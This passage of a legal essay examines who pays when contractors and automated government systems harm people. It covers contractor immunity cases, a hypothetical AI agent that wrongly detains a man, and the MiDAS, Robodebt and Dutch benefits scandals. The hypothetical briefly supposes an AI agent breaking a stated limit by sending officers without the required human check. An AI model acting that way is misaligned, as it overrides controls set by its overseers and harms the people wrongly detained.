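Alito dissented, joined by Chief Justice John Roberts and Justice Brett Kavanaugh. He argued that the Constitution gives only the federal government the power to wage war, so a state's injury law cannot govern security on a base in a war zone. Fluor intends to blame the military, which is immune from suit. Fluor's lawyers could therefore demand sensitive documents and question officers about why they let a former Taliban member onto the base. A jury might judge a strategy meant to win Afghan support, possibly under Afghan law. Alito also warned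 that contractors who fear lawsuits may hesitate to do what commanders want.

That last concern is weak on these facts, because a contractor that feared a lawsuit like Hencely's would have had more reason to obey the military and escort Nayeb. Alito's concern about evidence is more serious, since a trial can expose military decisions even when the claim does not challenge them. The majority answered that the Fourth Circuit itself thought the claims could be resolved without judging whether military decisions were reasonable. It also suggested that Congress could act.

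Hencely still has to prove negligence in the lower courts. In August, the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor* (2026) mentioned no ruling in the case since the Supreme Court's decision. It noted that Congress could restore the wider protection or narrow it further.

The decision also ended the *Saleh* test, and Thomas quoted Garland's dissent several times. It did not help the detainees in that case, who had already lost in 2009. It also did not save the verdict against CACI, which was overturned for lack of a cause of action.

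### What the government actually authorised

Together, the two decisions make a company's protection depend on what the government authorised. A contractor is protected when it carries out a lawful instruction, but not merely because it works for the government or in a war zone. It loses protection if it makes up its own rules or breaks the ones it was given. These points are settled, but the courts have not decided how detailed an instruction must be, and neither case involved software.

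Suppose a federal agency buys an AI agent that compares photographs, chooses whom to detain and sends officers to bring them in. The agent mistakes a man for someone with a similar name and face, and he spends three nights in a cell without his insulin. He becomes seriously ill and sues the vendor for negligence. Whether he wins would probably depend on what the agency had told the vendor.

| What the agency told the vendor | Closest precedent | Is the vendor protected? |
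|---|---|---|
| A method: use this database and send officers whenever the match score reaches 80 out of 100 | *Yearsley* and the helicopter hatch in *Boyle* | Probably, if the instruction was lawful |
| Only a goal: find and detain people with deportation orders | The air conditioner in *Boyle*; *Menocal* | Probably not |
| A limit, which the agent broke: never send officers until a human has checked the match | *Hencely* | Almost certainly not |

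The answers in the last column are inferences, because no appeals court is known to have applied these decisions to an AI agent.

**The agency specified the method.** The vendor would argue that the threshold the agency chose caused the mistake. The man could reply that the agency had no power to order arrests on such weak evidence, and *Yearsley* does not cover an unlawful instruction. But arresting the wrong person can be lawful if the officers' mistake was reasonable, so he might lose that argument.

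If the fault were in the model, the vendor's defense would be weaker. An agency can specify a database and a threshold, but it does not specify the billions of learned numbers that make a model confuse two faces. A general-purpose model sold to everyone also resembles the stock helicopter, whose features the government did not choose. And if the vendor knew the model often made this mistake and did not tell the agency, the vendor would fail *Boyle*'s third condition.

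It is also unclear whether *Boyle* or *Yearsley* would apply to an AI agent, because *Boyle* concerned a product, *Yearsley* concerned a service, and an agent can be sold as either. Appeals courts disagree about whether *Boyle* covers equipment supplied to civilian agencies such as ICE.

**The agency set only a goal.** The vendor chose the database, the threshold and the checks, much as GEO wrote its own cleaning policy. The vendor might argue that the agency authorised these choices by approving the finished system. Courts have been sceptical of approval without real scrutiny. In *Trevino v. General Dynamics Corp.* (1989), a case about divers who died in a submarine's diving chamber, the Fifth Circuit held that a government signature on the drawings did not protect the designer if officials had signed without substantive review.

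The vendor would have a much better argument if an official had studied the agent's error rate and accepted it. The White House requires a signed risk acceptance for high-impact AI, and that document could therefore help the vendor as well as a prosecutor by showing that the government had made the decision.

**The agent broke a stated limit.** The vendor would be in much the same position as Fluor, which ignored a rule about escorts. A company that promises to work within a limit is responsible for whether its tools do so, so the vendor should not succeed if it argues that the software broke the rule rather than the company. The result could be different if the agency's own staff had switched off the human check to save time, so both sides would need the agent's logs.

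Even without this protection, the vendor might win. The man would still have to prove negligence, and he might fail if the vendor had tested the limit thoroughly.

### Vague orders and detailed ones

Agencies buy AI agents partly to avoid specifying each step. The vendor then makes many of the choices and, under the combined rule, is liable for them. This is fairly good for victims, who then have a company to sue.

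A cautious vendor would therefore ask the agency to put the riskiest choices in writing. Detailed instructions can improve safety if officials think carefully about them, but they also shift blame to the agency. This is especially hard on victims under *Boyle*, which protects the company because the government is immune for its policy choices. When the company wins under *Boyle*, a claim against the government over the same choice is likely to fail too. Purchasing clauses that dictate how a vendor must behave could have a similar effect on the conduct they cover.

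An agency can also rewrite its instructions to help a contractor facing lawsuits. ICE's standards used to say that detainees in the voluntary work programme should earn at least a dollar a day. In June 2026, while GEO was fighting several lawsuits over pay, ICE revised them to say that detainees are not entitled to wages, according to Raw Story's *Trump-aligned prison company blasted for 'persistent attempts' to avoid labor laws* (2026). César Cuauhtémoc García Hernández, a law professor at Ohio State University, told the outlet that the change was a way of "insulating" the programme from legal challenges.

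The new wording may not protect GEO as much as that suggests. A statement that detainees are not entitled to wages does not order a company to pay them nothing. *Yearsley* also requires valid authority, and ICE cannot authorise forced labour that a federal statute forbids. A change made in 2026 should not excuse what a company did years earlier. In December the Supreme Court declined to hear GEO's appeal in a separate case over detainees' pay, leaving a $23 million judgment against it in place, as KIRO 7's *Supreme Court declines review in GEO detention center case* (2026) reported.

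The same kind of change to an AI contract would be harder to notice. An official could lower the match threshold or remove a check by editing a line of the agent's instructions, and later mistakes would look like the government's choice. Unless the agency or vendor kept dated copies of those instructions, a court might not be able to tell which ones applied on the day of the arrest.

Even a vendor with no protection may not pay for all the harm, because it can blame an agency that is not in court, as Fluor plans to do. Alito noted that under South Carolina law Fluor could have to pay all of Hencely's compensation even if the military was partly at fault. Many other states make each party pay only for its own share of the fault. If a jury in one of those states found the agency 60 percent responsible for the man's illness and the vendor 40 percent, he would collect 40 percent of his compensation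 from the vendor and would have to seek the rest from the government.

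## Claims against the state for automated enforcement

A victim who recovers only part of the damages from a vendor has to seek the rest from the government. Governments can usually afford to pay, and they decided to use the software. But many are immune from damages claims unless they have agreed to be sued, so victims may first need a law that lifts the immunity.

### Suing a government and its contractors together

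From late 2012 Australia held asylum seekers in a detention centre on Manus Island in Papua New Guinea. The company G4S ran the centre until March 2014, when Broadspectrum took over. Majid Kamasaee, an Iranian who spent 11 months there, sued both companies and Australia's federal government on behalf of 1,905 detainees. The detainees alleged that negligent treatment had injured them physically and psychologically, and they also claimed damages for false imprisonment. Papua New Guinea's Supreme Court had ruled the detention unconstitutional.

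The defendants settled in 2017 for A$70 million, or about A$37,000 per detainee, without admitting liability, according to the Supreme Court of Victoria's *Kamasaee v Commonwealth of Australia and Ors*. The settlement also provided almost A$20 million for legal costs. The court later refused a share to 64 people who had come forward too late.

Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Manus class action settled for $70 million* reported that each defendant's share is confidential, so the public cannot tell how much of the sum the contractors paid. The detainees were paid without anyone first having to decide how to divide the blame. A trial might have spent months on that question, because G4S and Broadspectrum had brought a third company, Wilson Security, into the case.

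Because the case was settled, no court decided who had imprisoned the detainees. The defendants maintained that Papua New Guinea had. Rory Walsh, a lawyer for the detainees, explained in Gulf Times' *Asylum seekers in Australia win multi million dollar payout* that denying liability allowed the government and its contractors to use the same defence in other cases.

### How MiDAS found fraud

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used software to take people's property, which required very few staff. Between October 2013 and August 2015, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) decided who had obtained unemployment benefits by fraud, set the penalty and began to collect the money. MiDAS was a fixed-rule program, but it did more than most of the AI systems that governments use today.

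A case could begin when a former employer objected to a claim or when MiDAS found a mismatch between someone's benefits and earnings. MiDAS had only quarterly earnings, so it divided them evenly among the quarter's 13 weeks. A dissenting judge in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc.*, a 2023 appeals ruling, gave the example of a woman who receives benefits in January and then earns $1,300 at a new job in March. MiDAS would assign $100 of those earnings to every week of the quarter, including the weeks in January when she had no work, and would flag her for possibly hiding income.

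MiDAS then sent her a questionnaire that did not contain the word "fraud". The first question was whether she had intentionally provided false information, and the program ignored the answer "no". The second was why she believed she was entitled to benefits, and it had eight possible answers. A logic tree, a set of branching rules, converted her choice into a result.

| Response to the second question | Result |
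|---|---|
| "I needed the money", or someone else had filed or certified the claim | Fraud |
| No reply within ten days | Fraud |
| One of four answers that suggested a misunderstanding, such as reporting net pay instead of gross pay | An overpayment by mistake, which she had to repay |
| "Other" | The case left the automatic process |

Most fraud findings resulted from a failure to reply to a questionnaire, according to a later investigation by the US Department of Labor. MiDAS searched six years of old claims, so it often sent questionnaires to people who had long since stopped receiving benefits. It mailed the questionnaire to whatever address was on file or posted it to an online account that the person might no longer check.

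Anyone MiDAS found guilty had to repay the benefits with a penalty of four times that amount, plus interest of 1 percent a month. Someone who had received $400 four years earlier would owe $3,232. MiDAS intercepted tax refunds automatically, but staff still handled wage seizures. The letters gave a phone number for questions, but state auditors found that the agency had left more than 90 percent of calls to that number unanswered.

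Michigan's Auditor General reviewed about 22,000 of the fraud findings, and 93 percent of them involved no fraud, according to Justia's *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019), a summary of an earlier appeals ruling. The dissenting judge in 2023 noted that others had since questioned this figure. According to the state's own evidence, there were 67,740 fraud findings in total. The claimants argued that at least half were wrong, which would mean MiDAS falsely accused people of fraud at least 33,870 times.

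The United Auto Workers union, a legal aid centre and several people accused of fraud brought the first lawsuit to change the system. The parties settled in 2017, as Michigan Public's *State settles lawsuit over false unemployment fraud claims* (2017) reported. The state agreed to suspend collection under the automated system, and the legislature banned fraud findings based solely on a discrepancy identified by a computer. The case dealt only with the state's future conduct, and the state paid no damages for what it had already done.

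### Cahoo's case shrinks from thousands of people to four

Patti Jo Cahoo and four others sought damages in federal court in 2017, on behalf of everyone in their position. The state was immune from such a claim there, so they sued officials personally, together with three companies that had worked on the system: FAST Enterprises, CSG Government Solutions and SAS Institute. They argued mainly that the defendants had denied them due process, the constitutional right to notice and a hearing before the government takes someone's property.

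In 2019 the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, let that claim proceed. If the allegations were true, MiDAS had cut off people's benefits immediately and seized their tax refunds without giving them a meaningful chance to respond. Since 1970 the Supreme Court had required a hearing before the government ends welfare payments, so the officials should have known that this was illegal. Qualified immunity did not protect them at that stage, even though a computer had ended the payments.

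In December 2020 the trial judge, David Lawson, refused to let the case continue as a class action, in which a few people sue for a whole group. The claims depended largely on whether each person had received the notices, which he would have had to examine individually. Lawson later dismissed one of the five original claimants because that man had suffered no constitutional injury. He also dismissed most of the officials, leaving only the agency's director, Sharon Moffett-Massey, and its policy chief, Stephen Geskey.

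By 2023 the evidence showed that the four remaining claimants' circumstances did not match the case that the Sixth Circuit had allowed to proceed in 2019. All four had stopped receiving benefits before MiDAS flagged them, so it had not cut off any current payments. It sent them notices giving them 30 days to object, and the state took their money or refused them new benefits only months or years later. The court voted two to one to grant both supervisors immunity, because no earlier case had clearly established that such notices and appeal rights were inadequate when the loss came so much later.

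The court also did not rule on the worst features of MiDAS, the automatic findings and the letters sent to old addresses, because Lawson had connected the two supervisors only to the wording of the questionnaires and notices. The majority agreed that it made no sense to let a program decide whether someone had committed fraud, which depends on the person's intent. Geskey had testified that he advised against using logic trees to find fraud and that nobody listened.

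The dissenting judge argued that the claimants lost their rights as soon as MiDAS found them guilty and demanded payment. Cahoo learned of her alleged $34,475 debt from her credit report. Another claimant, Michelle Davison, found out when the agency intercepted her tax refund. The right to appeal within 30 days was of little use to people who did not know about the decisions against them.

The dissent gives a more realistic account of what happened to these people. But qualified immunity depends on whether an earlier case was similar enough to warn the officials, and an agency that adopts a new system may easily create facts that no court has considered. The majority said it would have reached the same result if human staff had run the whole process.

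### What the vendors and the state paid

The claims against the companies lasted longer. SAS was no longer a defendant by 2021, when FAST and CSG asked Lawson to end the case against them without a trial. FAST, which had built MiDAS, argued that it had followed the agency's directions in good faith. Lawson denied both requests in his *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment*. He held that FAST could not rely on good faith because Michigan law at the time required the agency to appoint representatives to examine claims, and a program was not a representative. FAST had also promised that its product would comply with the law.

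CSG had managed the project and drafted the state's request for bids, which required software that could decide cases "without staff intervention". It had recommended averaging people's earnings when better information was missing. It had also advised telling people plainly that they were under investigation for fraud, but the agency ignored that advice. Lawson thought a jury could find that both companies had foreseeably contributed to the harm.

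The four claimants settled for $180,000, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *4 Michiganders falsely accused of unemployment fraud settle for $180K*, so no jury considered the question. Lawyers for FAST and CSG said the companies would clearly have won at trial.

People who sued the state itself in its own courts did better as a group. Grant Bauserman filed a class action there in 2015, and it reached the Michigan Supreme Court twice. In 2019 the court held that the time limit for suing ran from when the state took someone's money, not from the earlier fraud finding. In 2022 it allowed people to claim damages from the state for violations of the Michigan constitution. Three months later, the state agreed to pay $20 million.

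A judge gave the settlement final approval in January 2024, with about 3,200 people due an average of $6,250 each before legal fees. Their lawyer told Bridge Michigan that all of them would recover more than they had lost. But the agency had initially estimated that more than 40,000 people were affected, according to MIRS's *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement* (2024), so fewer than one in ten were due a share. One reason was a rule requiring people to notify the state of a claim within six months of the harm.

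The delay between the finding and the seizure therefore helped Bauserman meet the deadline but helped the officials defeat Cahoo. In total, the state paid about 110 times what the four claimants received from the vendor case, mainly because the state faced a group and the vendors faced four individuals.

### Robodebt

Australia made a similar mistake on a much larger scale. From 2015 Centrelink, the government's welfare agency, used a fixed-rule system known as Robodebt to look for people who had been overpaid. Benefits depended on what someone earned each fortnight, but the tax office's records covered longer periods, and Robodebt spread the income evenly across them. A student who earned A$13,000 in six months of work and nothing while on benefits for the rest of the year would appear to have earned A$500 every fortnight. If the student could not show otherwise, Centrelink might demand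 the benefits back.

Recipients, lawyers and journalists began to expose the problem in late 2016. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled that averaged income alone could not prove a debt. The government did not appeal. The tribunal's decisions at that level were private, so the government could continue the scheme without most recipients learning of the ruling. In November 2019 it conceded a test case in the Federal Court.

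Katherine Prygodicz, whom Centrelink had twice pursued for a debt of more than A$14,000, led a class action that covered 648,000 people. In 2021 the Federal Court approved a settlement of A$112 million, in addition to refunds and cancelled debts. The New Daily's *‘Shameful chapter’* (2021) reports that Justice Bernard Murphy called the scheme a "massive failure of public administration" but doubted that the government had known from the start that it was illegal. He said one should usually choose a "stuff-up" over a conspiracy as the explanation.

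A royal commission, an inquiry with the power to compel evidence, then obtained documents that the claimants' lawyers had never seen. In 2024 two group members asked to reopen the settlement because of this evidence. The government agreed to pay another A$475 million, more than four times the original amount, again without admitting liability. The court approved the new settlement on 23 June 2026. About 125,000 people had registered for a share.

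Most of them will not receive large sums. The Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) proposed fixed payments of A$350 to A$1,750. People can instead ask for an individual assessment, which allows up to A$50,000 for a personal injury such as a psychiatric illness. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* says those payments should start only in mid-2028. The company that financed the lawsuit planned to ask the court for A$71.25 million of the compensation.

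Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission examined what officials knew, found that two had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, and cleared four others, including Scott Morrison, a former social services minister who later became prime minister. One of the two, Mark Withnell, misled another department in 2015 while it was preparing the proposal for the cabinet. He presented averaging as a last resort after manual checks, but those checks could not have been done on the scale planned. Officials expected 867,000 cases in three years, and he knew that his department could investigate fewer than 30,000 a year by hand, according to Information Age's *Commission finds serious corrupt conduct in Robodebt rollout*.

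The other official, Serena Wilson, had misled the ombudsman during the 2017 investigation of the scheme. The commission did not refer either official to prosecutors. Its *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* explains that key admissions were inadmissible in a criminal trial and the remaining evidence was too weak. Prosecutors in the Nisour Square case had faced a similar obstacle with the guards' compelled statements.

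### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, software flagged people for closer inspection, but officials and judges caused most of the harm. The tax authority paid childcare benefits in advance and checked the claims later. For years it treated parents who had made small mistakes, such as missing a signature, as though they were entitled to nothing. Many had to repay everything they had received over a year or more, which could amount to tens of thousands of euros.

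From 2013 the authority used a risk model that learned from past cases to help decide which claims its staff should examine. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) found that the model gave people without Dutch nationality higher risk scores. Correcting the scores would have made the selection fairer, but it would not have stopped officials from demanding full repayment over a minor error.

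Suing the state did not help most parents at first, because the highest administrative court accepted the all-or-nothing approach until October 2019. The lawyer Eva González Pérez, the national ombudsman, two members of parliament, and journalists at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws kept raising the issue. In December 2020 a parliamentary inquiry described the parents' treatment as an "unprecedented injustice", and the cabinet resigned the following month. The government then set up a scheme that pays each recognised victim at least €30,000, and it has recognised more than 40,000 parents.

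| | MiDAS | Robodebt | Dutch childcare benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main error | Averaged earnings; treated silence as fraud | Averaged earnings | Biased selection; full repayment for small mistakes |
| Who exposed it | Claimants' lawyers, state auditors and the US Labor Department | Recipients, lawyers, journalists, then a royal commission | A lawyer, the ombudsman, politicians and journalists |
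| Compensation | $20 million from the state | A$112 million, then A$475 million, besides refunds | At least €30,000 per recognised parent |
| Officials | Two supervisors won immunity | Two found corrupt; no prosecutions | Cabinet resigned; prosecutors declined to investigate the tax authority |
| Vendors | $180,000 settlement with four people | None known to have paid victims | None known to have paid victims |

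The Dutch parents received far more per person than most victims of MiDAS or Robodebt will. They got it through a political decision, which was possible because the scandal had become large enough to bring down a government. Someone whom an AI agent wrongly detains cannot count on a similar decision, because the same mistake may not have harmed tens of thousands of others.

### Orders that stop or reverse a decision

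A court can sometimes cancel an unlawful decision without deciding who should pay damages. In April 2025 the US National Endowment for the Humanities terminated more than 1,400 grants worth over $100 million. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting project, had directed the cuts and used ChatGPT to help choose the grants. ChatGPT only helped with the decision, and withdrawing a grant is much milder than detaining someone, but the case shows how a court can treat a choice made with AI.

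On 7 May 2026 Judge Colleen McMahon ruled that the grant terminations were unlawful because DOGE had no authority to make them and they violated the constitutional rights to free speech and equal protection, according to Bloomberg Government's *Mass Termination of Humanities Grants Deemed Unlawful, Enjoined* (2026). Feldesman's *Federal Court Orders Reinstatement of More Than 1,400 NEH Grants* (2026) reported that she ordered the agency to reinstate the grants and barred the government from spending the money elsewhere.

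McMahon also strongly criticised how DOGE had used ChatGPT, but the ruling's main legal grounds would have applied even if staff had sorted the grants by hand. Claimants who can show that a decision exceeded an agency's powers may therefore not need to prove how the software reached its answer. The claimants in the grants case also got a ruling about 13 months after the terminations, whereas Bauserman's case took almost nine years. A reversal works best for something the government can give back, such as a grant or a tax refund, and cannot undo a harm such as three nights in a cell.

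Courts can also stop a system before it harms more people. In 2020 a Dutch court ordered the government to stop using SyRI, which combined personal data to identify possible benefit fraud, because the law behind it did not adequately protect privacy. As of early December 2026, no American court appears to have decided whether ICE may lawfully use ELITE or Mobile Fortify. In February a federal judge in Oregon restricted warrantless arrests in a case where an officer had testified about ELITE, but the order did not stop officers from using the software to decide where to look.

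Court orders against automated enforcement systems that protect people beyond those who sued have become harder to obtain. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court held that federal judges generally may not block a policy nationwide when only a few people have sued. A class action can still protect a large group, but an immigration statute bars lower courts from granting class-wide orders against the operation of certain detention and deportation rules.

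Individuals can sue the federal government for damages, but an exception for policy choices can defeat the claim. In 2017, FBI agents in Atlanta broke into the wrong house, detonated a flash grenade and pointed guns at Curtrina Martin and her partner. The agent in charge said his personal GPS device had directed him there, but nobody could check because he had thrown it away. In *Martin v. United States* (2025), the Supreme Court revived the family's lawsuit and told the lower court to reconsider whether the exception applied. The same question would arise if officers raided the wrong house because an AI agent gave them the wrong address. The government could argue that choosing the software was a policy decision, and the family could respond that failing to check the house number was not.

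### When every mistake is different

People can bring a group claim more easily when the same error affected all of them. Robodebt applied the same flawed calculation to hundreds of thousands of people, so one ruling on income averaging could decide the central question for all of them. The government could also search its records for debts based on averaging and cancel them. People would rarely hire a lawyer over a debt of a few hundred dollars, but a class action lets them share the cost.

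An AI agent may make a different mistake in each case. It might confuse one man with his brother, rely on an old address for another and misread a court record for a third. Each mistake would need separate evidence of what the agent had read and done. MiDAS used standard forms and applied the same rules to everyone, but Cahoo's class action still failed, largely because the court would have had to find out whether each person had received the notices. With an agent, the court might also have to examine the agent's reasoning in each case.

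The closest precedent may be *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), in which the Supreme Court refused to let about 1.5 million women sue together for discrimination in pay and promotion. Local managers had made the decisions at their own discretion, so no single reason explained why each woman had lost out. A government could make the same argument about an AI agent that weighs each case on its own facts.

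The comparison has limits, because thousands of managers each use their own judgment, while an agency may run one model everywhere. Claimants could focus on questions about the agency's conduct that are the same in every case, such as whether it had the power to let software order detentions, whether it ignored a known error rate, or whether it gave people any chance to object. A court could answer those questions once and order the agency to stop without examining each arrest.

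Compensation is harder to award to a group. Suppose an agent ordered 10,000 detentions, and experts found that 30 of a random sample of 500 were wrong. They could estimate that about 600 people had a claim, but they would have identified only 30 of them. To find the rest, someone would have to check the other 9,500 cases against the agent's logs and outside records. The agency could do this more cheaply than the victims, so a court order requiring it to review the cases and notify everyone affected might help victims more than the right to sue individually.
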